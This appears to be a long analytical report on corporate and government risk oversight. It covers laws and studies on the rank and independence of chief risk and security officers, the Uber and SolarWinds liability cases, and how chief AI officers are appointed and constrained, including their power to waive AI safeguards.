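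*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studies banks that had a chief risk officer (CRO) because the law required it, not by choice. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of 2010, required listed banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a CRO, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. The study covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

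The researchers first compared the banks that the law forced to change with banks that the law also covered but that already complied:

effect = change in risk at the forced banks − change in risk at the compliant banks

The subtraction removes any improvement that all banks shared as the crisis faded. Next, the researchers compared banks on either side of the size limits, assuming that a bank just above $50 billion is much like one just below it. Neither method showed that a CRO or a risk committee reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that a CRO increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but the researchers could not attribute the fall to either requirement.

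This is a better test of cause and effect than the earlier studies, but it has weaknesses. Few banks are close to $50 billion, so the researchers had to include banks from $20 billion to $80 billion, which are not very similar. Banks also had almost five years to comply, and other parts of the same law, such as its stress tests, could have hidden a small effect.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also examined a narrower question than the other two studies. They knew whether a bank had a CRO but not whom the CRO reported to, so they could not test the reporting line that Aebi and colleagues examined. They suggest that their results complement those of Ellul and Yerramilli, because other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a CRO. A bank that had long wanted a powerful CRO could pay one well and listen to the advice, while a bank that had to appoint one by a legal deadline could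 do so and carry on as before. For the same reason, a company that moves its CISO out of IT only because a customer or regulator insists may gain less than one that chooses to.

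## Laws that fix the officer's rank, independence and liability

Some governments have fixed part of the CISO's position by law without waiting for better evidence. US federal law puts the officer under the CIO, while India's central bank forbids this. New York relies mainly on the board, and South Korea regulates the officer's rank, powers and what other jobs the officer may hold. In the United States, two security chiefs have faced court cases over what they disclosed, or failed to disclose, outside the company.

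### Federal agencies and New York's banks

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires the head of each US federal agency to delegate security to the agency's chief information officer (CIO). The CIO must designate a "senior agency information security officer" to "carry out the Chief Information Officer's responsibilities" for security. This officer is poorly placed to check the CIO's security work because they do it on the CIO's behalf.

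FISMA protects the officer's time and staff by requiring that security be "that official's primary duty" and that the officer head an office with "the mission and resources" to help the agency comply. Congress had already used the same arrangement in a 2002 law. A 2016 bill to take responsibility for security away from the health department's CIO did not become law.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies with a state licence. Its cybersecurity regulation, in force since March 2017, required each company to designate a "qualified individual" as CISO to run its security programme and enforce its security policy. The CISO could work for an outside contractor, but had to report to the board in writing at least once a year. The regulation did not specify who the CISO's boss should be, so a bank could leave the CISO under the CIO.

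In July 2022, the department published a draft amendment that would have required the CISO to have "adequate independence and authority" to see that the company managed its cyber risks properly. The formal proposal that November dropped the reference to independence but kept authority, including the ability to "direct sufficient resources" to security.

A company could reasonably object to both versions. The July draft did not specify whom the CISO had to be independent of, so a bank could not tell whether it had to move the CISO out of IT or only let the CISO speak freely. The power to direct resources is clearer, but it would let the CISO decide how much to spend on security compared with everything else, a decision that normally belongs to the CEO and the board.

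The rule the department adopted in November 2023 contains neither requirement. Instead, the board must confirm that management has "allocated sufficient resources" to security. The CISO still reports to the board in writing every year, and the report must now cover plans for fixing serious weaknesses. The CISO must also promptly report significant incidents to the board "or senior officer(s)". The regulation's definition of a senior officer includes whoever is responsible for information systems, so a CISO could apparently meet this duty by telling the CIO.

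The adopted rule also gives the CISO some power by requiring both the CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive to sign an annual filing, which either certifies that the company materially complied with the regulation or acknowledges that it did not. A CISO who thinks the company fell short can refuse to sign the certification, and the CEO then has to explain the missing signature to the regulator. But signing also means personally vouching for a programme whose budget other people set.

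### Rules that separate security from IT

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, set stricter independence requirements in its 2014 standards for large banks, originally those with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards cover risk management in general, not the CISO in particular. A bank's chief risk executive must have "unrestricted access" to the board, and the board or its risk committee must approve that executive's appointment, removal and pay. No "front line unit executive" may oversee an independent risk management unit.

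Front line units include those that provide technology services to the rest of the bank and are accountable for the risks involved. A CIO will usually run such a unit, so a CISO who reports to the CIO cannot count as part of independent risk management. The OCC still lets a bank keep its CISO under the CIO if the bank sets up a separate group to check security, as JPMorgan Chase does.

In 2023 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued directions on IT governance that forbid a bank's CISO from having "any direct reporting relationship with the Head of IT Function". The CISO reports instead to the executive who oversees risk management, and the bank may not give the CISO any "business targets". The ban on targets addresses the bonus problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed. A CISO outside the IT department who earned a bonus for new accounts would still have much the same reason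 as a CIO to let a launch go ahead.

The Indian rule is easy to check, because an organisation chart shows whether a bank complies. But it would not have helped Equifax, whose CISO was already outside IT.

### South Korea's first two attempts

South Korea has amended its rules on CISOs three times since 2018. The rules are in the *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection*, or Network Act, which the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처) publishes in English. They apply to "providers of information and communications services", which include telephone companies and any company that runs a website or sells through an online marketplace, as Yoon and Won (2021) explain in *Suggestions for Legal Status of Chief Information Security Officer (CISO)*.

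| Change | Passed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| CISOs of large companies may not hold other posts | 28 May 2018 | 13 June 2019 |
| Smaller companies may appoint a CISO of lower rank | 21 May 2021 | 9 December 2021 |
| Executive rank, duties over staff and budget, reports to the board | 12 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Yearly government assessments of companies' security | 12 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

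Before 2019, companies had to have a CISO, but the law let that person hold any other post and required no professional qualifications. In a 2018 bulletin on Chambers, a legal directory, the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee described the change and expected the new rules to begin in May 2019, a year after the National Assembly passed them. But Yoon and Won cite a ministry notice that gives the start date as 13 June 2019, so the year seems to have run from the law's promulgation on 12 June 2018.

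Under the amended article, the CISO of a large company may not "hold another office concurrently", except for related work such as serving as the company's privacy officer. The ban applies to companies with at least 5 trillion won in assets (about $4 billion), and to those with at least 500 billion won that must have their security management certified, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *CISO 지정·신고제도 관련 정보통신망법 개정과 시사점* (2021).

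This ban is narrower than India's. It stops a large company from making one person both CIO and CISO, but the CISO can still report to the CIO. It resembles FISMA's "primary duty" clause, which also protects the officer's time without making the officer independent.

The law also required the CISO to be "executive-level" but did not clearly define the term. According to Shin & Kim, critics complained that companies exploited this vagueness and that the government could not punish them for an unsuitable appointment. The 2021 amendment replaced the term with ranks that depended on the company's size. Companies banned from letting their CISO hold other posts had to appoint a director. If they broke the ban, they could be fined 10 million won for a first violation and up to 30 million won for later ones, as Jo reports in *Relief for SME Chief Information Security Officers*. The highest fine,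 about $25,000, was a weak deterrent because it was far less than a large company pays a senior executive.

The amendment relaxed the rules for other companies, which could appoint the head of the security department as CISO. If a company was too small to have to report a CISO to the government, the law treated its owner or chief executive as the CISO. Under the draft decree that Yoon and Won examined, a department head qualified only if he or she took instructions directly from the owner. Such a CISO would have ranked below an executive but had a shorter reporting line than many executives have.

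Yoon and Won argued that assets and revenue were the wrong test because they are poor measures of whether a company has enough people to form a security team or how much an attack on it would harm the public. They proposed a scale based on the number of employees and the industry. By their count, it would have required the CISO to be a director at 843 businesses, another executive at 9,684 and a department head at 15,485, or about 26,000 businesses in all. The existing rules covered about 39,000 companies, but the country had only about 27,800 security specialists with the highest qualification grade, too few for each company to have one as its CISO.

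Many companies seem not to have followed the rules closely. *A Study on The Selection Process for Those Subject to Reporting Obligation* (Yang, Lee and Kang, 2024) found that 99.1% of large companies and 93.8% of mid-tier ones had reported a CISO to the government, but only 36.1% of medium-sized ones had. The study also surveyed about 2,000 companies, most of which had reported a CISO. Of the companies that had reported one, 34.3% said the CISO was at director level, 17.2% said it was the chief executive, and 29.8% said it was a department head or someone lower. The lowest ranks were fairly common even at large and mid-tier companies. Among companies that had not reported a CISO, 87.9% either did not know whether they had to or thought they did not.

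### The 2026 amendments

In 2025, hackers broke into South Korea's three main mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, and several financial companies. The National Assembly responded by combining 24 bills into one amendment, according to the Korean technology news site Digital Today. Yulchon's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act, Its Enforcement Decree* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it on 12 March 2026 and the government promulgated it on 31 March. Edaily's *반복 해킹에 과징금…CISO 임원 지정·이용자 통지 의무화* (2026) reports that it took effect in October.

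Companies larger than medium-sized must now appoint an executive as CISO. The largest companies already had to, so the change mainly affects companies between those two sizes, which could previously appoint a department head. Bang (2026) reports in *CISO 직위 임원 격상*, a ZDNet Korea article, that medium-sized companies may still appoint a department head and that companies that have to promote or replace their CISO have a six-month grace period. Many companies will therefore not have to comply until about the end of March 2027.

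The amendment also adds to the CISO's duties, which now include "managing personnel and budgeting necessary for information security" and reporting on security to the board, according to BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026). This goes further than New York's adopted rule, but it may not give the CISO control of the money. Shin & Kim's *개정 정보통신망법 시행 및 추가 개정안 관련 동향* (2026) uses the Korean term 편성, which means drawing up a budget, and someone else can still cut the budget after the CISO draws it up.

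Companies that must notify the government of their CISO must also form a security committee. The CISO chairs it, and the heads of IT development, privacy, personnel and finance are members. Bang explains that the committee discusses matters such as security staffing and spending. The CISO then reports the results to the CEO and, on major matters, to the board. Such a committee might have helped at a company like Equifax, where the leaders of IT and security did not regularly attend the meetings on new threats. It would at least give the CISO a regular chance to request funding with the head of finance present.

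A draft decree of July 2026 would also have given the CISO the power to review the security of new IT systems and check contractors' security, according to An (2026), in *침해사고로 2시간 넘게 서비스 멈추면 이용자 통지해야⋯과기부 입법예고*. The right to review systems before the company adopts them gives the CISO early information that an executive title does not provide.

Most of the companies affected already had a CISO of the required rank. Digital Today reports that 537 of the 757 companies that published security information for 2025 (70.9%) had an executive as CISO. Among the 513 listed companies with revenue of at least 300 billion won, the share was 67.4%, so about 167 had to raise their CISO's rank. Transport and warehousing had the lowest share of any industry, at 40.9%.

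Managers at mid-sized companies told Digital Today that South Korea had few security specialists qualified to be executives, and that six months was too short to find one. One manager expected many companies to consider giving the CISO title to their CTO, and warned that this could be "only a formal appointment". A smaller company might be able to do this, because the ban on holding other posts has applied only to the largest companies. The rank requirement was meant to strengthen the CISO, but a company that met it this way would make the officer less independent, because it would replace a department head who worked only on security with an executive who also had products to deliver.

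The amendment also gives companies a financial reason to take the post seriously. The government can fine a company up to 3% of the relevant revenue for two or more security incidents within five years caused intentionally or by gross negligence, according to Chambers' *Amendments to the Network Act Passed by the National Assembly*. The company pays the fine, not the CISO. Digital Today reports that lawyers expect the authorities to consider the CISO's rank and reports to the board when they judge negligence.

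### Whether the Korean rules have worked

There appears to be no study, in Korean or English, of whether these rules have reduced breaches. Yang and colleagues measured compliance, and Yoon and Won estimated how many businesses their proposal would cover.

The closest study, *Impact of Security Management Activities on Corporate Performance* (2025), uses official disclosures by 545 Korean companies to test whether a company does better when its CISO works independently or when its CISO is also the CIO. Combining the roles could plausibly help a small technology company that cannot afford two executives. But the study measures sales and operating profit, so like Gao's income study it cannot show whether either arrangement keeps attackers out. Its abstract reports that high IT spending was associated with worse performance, and mentions no effect of either arrangement.

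The 2025 attacks are weak evidence against the earlier rules. All three mobile carriers are large enough that the ban on CISOs holding other posts had applied to them for about six years, and hackers still got in. But mobile carriers hold data on most of the population and attract skilled attackers, and nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if their CISOs had held second jobs.

The law's size thresholds would allow a better test. Researchers could compare companies with slightly more than 5 trillion won in assets to those with slightly less, before and after June 2019, much as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did with US banks, though probably few companies are close to the threshold. The 2026 amendment will be harder to evaluate because it also requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours of learning of them and lets the government investigate on suspicion alone. Known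 breaches may therefore rise even if companies become more secure.

### Joe Sullivan and the hackers Uber paid

Lawmakers and prosecutors can also influence a CISO by holding the officer personally liable. The best-known criminal case is that of Joe Sullivan, chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2016, Sullivan testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, which was investigating Uber's security because of a 2014 breach. About ten days later, hackers told Uber they had taken its data. They had copied records on about 57 million passengers and drivers.

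Uber did not tell the FTC. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people who find flaws and report them responsibly. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach in November 2017.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and taking steps to conceal it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect prison. On appeal, Sullivan argued among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there had been no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

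Sullivan's supporters point out that he did not act alone. Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment, and prosecutors did not charge him. This is a fair complaint about who was prosecuted, but it does little to excuse what Sullivan did. The case also shows that giving the CISO access to the CEO does not ensure that the regulator learns of a breach, since Uber's CEO knew about this one and the regulator did not hear about it.

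### SolarWinds and its security chief

In 2020 it emerged that Russian government hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company that makes software for managing IT networks. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the updates. In October 2023, the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sued the company and Timothy Brown, who had led its security work before the attack and later became its CISO. The SEC accused them of misleading investors about the company's security.

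The SEC relied heavily on the difference between what SolarWinds published and what its staff wrote to one another. A statement on the company's website described strong password rules and access controls, but Brown had warned in an internal presentation that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state". The SEC also argued that weak cybersecurity could violate a law requiring companies to keep adequate accounting controls.

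In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He held that accounting controls are about a company's finances and do not cover its defences against hackers. He also dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds described the attack after discovering it. But he let the SEC proceed with its fraud claim over the website statement, including against Brown. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, saying the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

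The outcome leaves CISOs with little certainty about their liability. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, but the 2024 ruling accepted that a security chief can in principle be liable for a false public statement about security. Brown also spent two years as a defendant, which may deter other CISOs whatever the result.

### Blame without authority

Many CISOs complain, with some justification, that they are blamed for other people's decisions. The CIO's staff may decide when to install a patch, the CEO and CFO decide how much to spend, and the general counsel often decides whether to disclose a breach. New York's adopted rule shows the problem fairly clearly, because it dropped the CISO's power to direct resources but still requires the CISO's signature.

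The Uber and SolarWinds cases fit the complaint about blame without authority less well than CISOs often suggest. Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan with letting hackers in, and the surviving claim against Brown concerned how the company's security was described, not how good it was. An officer can describe a company's passwords accurately without the large budget needed to fix them. The SEC also tried to treat weak defences as a violation in themselves, which would have been closer to blame without authority, but that attempt failed in court.

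Supporters of liability reply that it deters concealment. Without it, a CISO whose boss wants to hide a breach has little to counter the threat of dismissal. The risk of a criminal conviction gives the CISO a strong reason to refuse and an argument that the boss will understand. This could matter fairly often, since about a fifth of the security chiefs in Splunk's survey had been pressured not to report a compliance problem. Liability might then partly substitute for independence, even for a CISO who reports to the CIO.

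But liability can also discourage clear warnings. The SEC used Brown's own warnings against him, so a cautious CISO may give the next one by phone instead of in writing, or describe a serious weakness more vaguely, and the board would learn less. Punishment can also encourage collusion, as in Kofman and Lawarree's model, if both the CEO and the CISO would suffer when a breach became known.

The effect of liability probably depends on what the law punishes. If CISOs are liable for breaches, they will want to hide them, and good candidates may refuse to work at the companies with the worst security, which need them most. If CISOs are liable only for lying or concealing a breach, an honest one at a badly defended company has much less to fear. New York's rule is close to the second approach because a CISO can sign an acknowledgement that the company did not comply, instead of certifying compliance.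 This protects the CISO only if the company lets them see enough to know whether it complied.

Under Erwin's principle that authority should match responsibility, an executive who refuses to pay for a repair would be liable for that refusal, and the CISO would be liable for reporting the problem accurately. New York partly applies this principle by requiring the CEO's signature alongside the CISO's. South Korea has instead tried to match authority to responsibility by giving the CISO more say over staff and money and fining the company. It is too early to tell which approach works better because many Korean companies are still in the grace period.

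## Chief AI officers in companies and government agencies that use AI

Most organisations with a chief AI officer (CAIO) seem to have created the post to get more out of a new technology, whereas Citicorp created the first CISO post because thieves had got into its payment system. In *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*, Schmitt (2024) used a database of executives' job titles to track the spread of CAIOs. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, 29 organisations worldwide had a chief-level AI executive. By August 2026, according to an updated version of the paper, 258 did. Of these, 127 had a post with only AI in the title and 134 had a combined post, such as chief data and AI officer (three had both).

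A chief AI officer (CAIO) is usually responsible for both expanding the use of AI and setting rules for it. Kell (2025) reports in *You just hired your first CAIO. Now what?* that the CAIO's goals at Fetch, a shopping rewards app, include setting company-wide AI governance and planning how to bring AI products to market. Howie Xu, the CAIO of the security software company Gen Digital, told Kell that a company doesn't really need a CAIO if it only wants AI to make its staff more productive.

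### What the White House asks of agencies

US federal agencies had less choice, because an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required each of them to appoint a CAIO. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined the job in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which gave the officer 21 duties. Ten were about coordinating the agency's use of AI, four about promoting it and seven about managing its risks. The officer had to both advocate the "opportunities and benefits of AI" to staff and the public and oversee whether the agency followed the safety rules. By July 2024, at least 57 agencies had appointed someone, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

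President Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept the CAIO post. Under the new memorandum, a CAIO is to "champion" the agency's AI goals (AGORA's unofficial copy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They still oversee compliance with the risk rules, so the shift toward promoting AI is more in tone than in listed duties.

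| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at major agencies | Senior executive level | Same |
| Lowest grade elsewhere | GS-15, the top of the main civil service pay scale | GS-14 |
| Can the CIO be the CAIO? | Yes, with significant expertise in AI | Same |
| Priority of AI in the job | "A primary role" at major agencies | No such requirement |
| AI governance board at major agencies | Deputy secretary chairs, CAIO is vice-chair, at least two meetings a year | Same chairs, no minimum number of meetings |
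| Who can rule that a use on OMB's list of risky uses is not risky | Only the CAIO | An "appropriate agency official", whom the CAIO can overrule |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt from most safeguards if small, short and certified by the CAIO |

Neither memorandum specifies whom the CAIO reports to. The officer only has to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary, a department's second-in-command. FISMA makes security the primary duty of a federal agency's CISO, but neither memorandum requires AI to be the CAIO's primary duty. An agency can therefore appoint its CIO as CAIO, even though the CIO already has a full-time job.

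### The power to waive safeguards

Both memoranda require safeguards for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, which M-25-21 calls "high-impact" AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program, for example, predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Before using such AI, an agency normally has to test it, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not develop it review the results.

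A CAIO can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO cannot delegate this decision and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver.

The 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, words the test for a waiver exactly as the earlier memorandum did, as shown by a copy in records published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) mistakenly calls the 2025 test broader and more permissive.

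The rules became looser at an earlier step, when the agency decides whether the safeguards apply. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be risky. In 2024, only the CAIO could take a system out of that category, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Since 2025, another official can do so by notifying the CAIO in writing. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision, but the CAIO has to give OMB the decision itself only if OMB asks.

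This change has some merit, because M-25-21 encourages agencies to have the official responsible for a project's results also accept its risks, which is how the division between risk owners and risk overseers is supposed to work. The CAIO can still declare the system high-impact. But an official who wants to launch a project now makes the first judgment on whether it needs safeguards, and a CAIO whom the White House has told to advocate for AI has little reason to revisit that judgment.

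It is hard to tell how freely CAIOs waive safeguards. Langevin compared four agencies' plans. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected no waivers. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for the government, had not disclosed whether they had any.

### Who holds the federal posts

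Many federal CAIOs also hold another post. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a list updated in October 2026, names one person as both CIO or acting CIO and head of AI at the departments of Commerce, Labor, and Health and Human Services, and at the FTC. At Agriculture and State, the CAIO is also the chief data officer. The list marks the post as "unknown" at six agencies, either because the last holder left or because it was unclear whether a new CIO had taken over the title.

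Gregory Barbaccia, the federal government's CIO, also began calling himself federal CAIO, according to FedScoop's *The US government has its first federal chief AI officer*. The CAIO Council's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* page lists the federal CAIO as chair of the agencies' joint council and Barbaccia as its leader.

Nick Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a research group, says in GovCIO Media's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* that agencies probably merged the data and AI posts because both are fairly new. Whatever the reason for combining roles, when a CIO who is also the CAIO considers waiving a safeguard, the "critical agency operations" it would impede may be the CIO's own systems. Langevin adds that some CAIOs are career officials with their own staff, while others are temporary or have unrelated duties and little support.

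More recent changes have affected the officers' circumstances more than their powers. In March 2026, OMB issued a policy meant to hold agency CIOs more accountable for technology programmes, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB issues new policy on federal IT transparency and acquisition oversight*. CIOs who also serve as CAIOs may therefore have less time for AI. In August, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

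In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The State Department extended the change to official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). Several agencies now have a chief super intelligence officer, who does the chief AI officer's job.

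### How many companies have a CAIO

Surveys suggest that CAIOs are common in companies. Amazon Web Services surveyed 3,739 senior IT decision-makers in several countries, and Kell reports that 60% of their organisations had a CAIO in 2025 and another 26% planned to appoint one in 2026. The share with a CAIO was 76% in IBM's 2026 study and about 38.5% in another survey.

Amazon's and IBM's figures could both be right, since many companies that planned to appoint a CAIO may have done so by the time IBM asked. Growth in appointments cannot easily explain the third figure, and none of the three fits Schmitt's count of job titles. Schmitt found only 70 first appointments of a chief-level AI executive between 2016 and 2025 among 6,801 US companies, most of them listed. That is about 1% of the companies, whereas Amazon's rate would imply roughly 4,000 appointments.

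The 1% figure is too low, partly because some of the companies disappeared before anyone was appointing CAIOs. The average year in Schmitt's data has about 4,900 companies, and using that number raises the share to 1.4%. The database is also incomplete. It covers directors and senior managers, so it may leave out a CAIO three levels below the CEO. The database that Gao used had a similar problem, listing no CISO at about 95% of large companies. But even if Schmitt found only one in ten CAIOs, the true share would be around 14%.

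The surveys' figures are probably too high, for much the same reasons that Splunk found so many CISOs reporting to the CEO. Respondents may count whoever leads AI work as the CAIO, whatever that person's title. Schmitt counts titles, which leaves out companies where a CIO or a committee is in charge of AI.

In Schmitt's data, a company with ten times the assets of another also had about three times the odds of appointing an AI executive, so a survey of large companies will find many more of these executives. Amazon and IBM sell AI services, and they benefit if a customer thinks most of its competitors already have a CAIO. The surveys are therefore better evidence that most large organisations have someone in charge of AI than that most have an executive with the title of CAIO.

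Chief AI officers (CAIOs) tend to stay in the post longer than their reputation suggests. A 2025 Forbes article claimed that CAIO posts often dissolve within two years. Schmitt estimates that 74% of CAIOs are still in the post after 24 months and that the median stay is 37 months. The median is 16 months if only CAIOs who have already left are counted, but this figure is lower because most appointments are too recent to have ended.

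### Whom the CAIO reports to

Less is known about CAIOs' reporting lines than about CISOs'. Kell found that CAIOs disagree about whom they should report to, and that their bosses include CEOs, CIOs, CTOs and COOs.

Andrew Chin, the CAIO of the investment manager AllianceBernstein, reports to the chief operating officer. He insisted that a CAIO should not report to a technology executive because "the focus has to be on the outcomes, not on the tools". The usual argument against having CISOs report to CIOs is instead that a CIO would suppress bad news. Chin was previously the company's chief risk officer, so he presumably knows how to look for bad news.

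Intuit, which makes accounting software, has its CAIO report to the CTO, and the two plan the company's investments in products built around AI together. This makes sense at a company that sells AI, since the CTO's engineers build what the CAIO wants. But at an investment manager, the people whose work AI will change are mostly outside the technology department.

These two companies' choices don't show which arrangement works better. They also may not last, because CISOs who replaced a predecessor reported to the CIO more often than CISOs in new posts did, and nearly all CAIO posts are still new.

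The title also seems to have spread faster than the power that should go with it. In the full history of a database of the top earners whose pay US companies disclose, Schmitt found only nine executives with AI in their titles. Only 10% of CAIO appointments carried board-level seniority. If pay is a better sign of power than a title, as it may have been for banks' risk officers, most CAIOs are not yet very powerful.

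### The case for putting the CAIO beside the CEO

Schmitt argues that a CAIO should be close to the CEO and belong to the top management team. Companies absorbed earlier technologies, such as the internet and cloud computing, into existing executives' jobs, but Schmitt thinks AI is harder to absorb because of how the technology works. An AI system makes judgments, such as whom to lend to, that nobody specified in advance, so responsibility for a bad judgment is spread among the people who built the system, chose its data and accepted its answer. Decisions made while training or configuring the system shape those judgments, so checking how staff use it comes too late. The system's performance can also change after launch as the world changes, so somebody has to keep checking it.

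This creates the same kind of problem as pollution. The sales department benefits from an AI system that approves customers quickly, but the whole company bears the harm if the system discriminates. Each department will therefore spend too little on safeguards. An executive responsible for the whole company's AI can weigh both the benefits and the harms, but only with authority over departments that would prefer to make their own decisions. According to Schmitt, this requires a seat in top management, a budget and formal rights to decide. A CAIO without them may make things worse by adding another person with a partial claim to authority over AI.

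The paper's evidence does not test this theory. Job titles do not show whom a CAIO reports to or what the CAIO can decide, and Schmitt did not measure whether companies with a powerful CAIO had fewer AI failures. If CAIOs exist mainly to control the harm that AI can do, we would expect more of them in regulated industries such as banking and health care, but Schmitt found no significant difference after adjusting for company size and for whether the company was in the technology industry.

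The theory also assumes that a high-ranking CAIO will use their authority to restrain the use of AI as well as promote it. But a CEO who has told investors that AI will cut costs may want the CAIO only to promote it.

### The CIO's conflict inside one person

Companies hire a CISO to limit harm, but they mostly hire a CAIO for other reasons. Schmitt searched 141 announcements of AI executives' appointments for words connected with different parts of the job. Words about creating value, such as "growth" and "customer", appeared in 83%, and words about governance and risk, such as "ethics" and "compliance", in only 23%. The method exaggerates the gap, since any company is likely to use "customer" when describing itself. But it counts words anywhere in the text, so fewer than a quarter of these announcements presented governing AI as part of the job.

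The CAIO of a hypothetical insurer has promised the CEO that AI will decide half of all claims by December. In October, tests show that the AI wrongly rejects 4% of valid claims, while staff wrongly reject 2%. If the AI handles 5,000 valid claims a month, each month about 100 more people will be refused money they are owed. The CAIO can delay the launch and miss the target, or go ahead and hope to improve the system later. The CEO can easily count the claims that AI handles, but will hear about wrongful rejections only if customers complain. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the CAIO will give most attention to the task that is easier to measure.

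When a CIO wants to launch on time and a CISO wants to wait, the same conflict is between two people, so the company can move the CISO out of the CIO's department and let the CEO hear from both. Having the insurer's CAIO report to the CEO instead of the CIO would not separate the two goals, because the CAIO would still have to keep the promise about December. Access to the board also helps little if the CAIO would rather not use it. The main remedy that people propose for CISOs, a different boss, therefore does not address the main problem with CAIOs.

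A CISO who built a faulty login system also has to judge their own work. Combining the roles has advantages, too. A CAIO who helps departments use AI learns early what they are planning, while departments may hide their plans from someone who can only say no. A CAIO also has a selfish reason to be careful, since a scandal over rejected claims could set back AI at the company for years. This reason is strongest for failures that happen quickly and make the news, and weaker for slow harm that comes to light after the CAIO has left. Half of CAIOs leave within about three years.

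The White House has the CAIO promote AI where the risk is low and limit the risk where it is high. This division would be sensible if everyone agreed on which uses were high-risk. But the temptation to go easy on a project arises when someone has to decide whether it counts as high-impact, and the CAIO, who is also responsible for promoting AI, makes the final decision within the agency.

### Splitting the job

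The most direct remedy is to have one person promote AI and another check it. Australia's government could split the roles this way. Its agencies have an accountable official (AO), who answers for how they carry out its AI policy, and a minister has ordered them to appoint CAIOs as well. But according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*, when the site contacted 30 departments and agencies, most seemed likely to add the CAIO's duties to an existing senior job. Some people could end up as both AO and CAIO, which would undo the split.

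Gao found opposite results for digital officers and CISOs. Though weak, these results give some support to splitting the job, because they suggest that the person promoting a technology should work near IT and the person checking it should not. The main objection, as with moving security out of IT, is that the checker would lose touch with the technical work and need their own expert staff. People who understand AI well enough to question its builders are expensive to hire, and most would probably prefer to do development work.

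A company could get much of the benefit more cheaply by moving only the decisions where the conflict is worst to someone else. The CAIO would still promote AI and write the rules, but someone with no adoption target would decide which projects needed safeguards and who could skip them. At the insurer, the CAIO could still argue for a December launch but could not approve it alone.

### Giving AI risk to the CISO or the CRO

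A company can also leave the CAIO to promote AI and make an executive whose job is already to limit harm responsible for AI risk. Judging by Splunk's 2026 survey, many CISOs think this has already happened. Some banks may find it easier to use the CRO. For instance, an independent risk function like the one that checks security at JPMorgan Chase could question a CAIO in the same way. AllianceBernstein did nearly the reverse by making a former CRO its CAIO. He has experience managing risk, but he now has AI projects of his own to deliver.

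The main objection is that much AI risk has little to do with what these executives know. The insurer's AI rejects valid claims without being attacked, and a CISO's staff may never have had to judge whether a claim is valid. Schmitt argues more generally that an executive who adds AI to an existing job has less attention for it and often lacks the right skills. A CISO who reports to the CIO would also face the same conflict when overseeing AI, particularly if the CIO's department runs it. A CRO avoids that problem but may be far from the engineers, which matters more when a system's behaviour changes after launch.

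### Using a committee

The GSA sends waiver requests to both its CAIO and a board of senior leaders from across the agency, which reports to the agency's head. A second opinion is worth having because the GSA has a strong interest in spreading AI, having launched a platform in 2025 to help the whole government adopt it. But according to Langevin, the CAIO co-chairs the board, and so helps to run the body that should check the CAIO's judgment.

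Schmitt notes that committee members with different goals take time to agree, and that when something goes wrong it is unclear who should answer for it. Members also depend on the information they are given. If the CAIO writes the papers for the meeting, the other members will probably see the project as the CAIO does.

Even a well-informed committee meets too rarely to monitor AI systems that change between meetings. M-24-10 required major agencies' boards to meet at least twice a year, and M-25-21 sets no minimum. The GSA partly addresses this with an AI safety team that reviews uses that may be high-impact and works out how to make them comply. Such a team can bring the board problems that the CAIO has not raised, if it does not need the CAIO's permission to do so.

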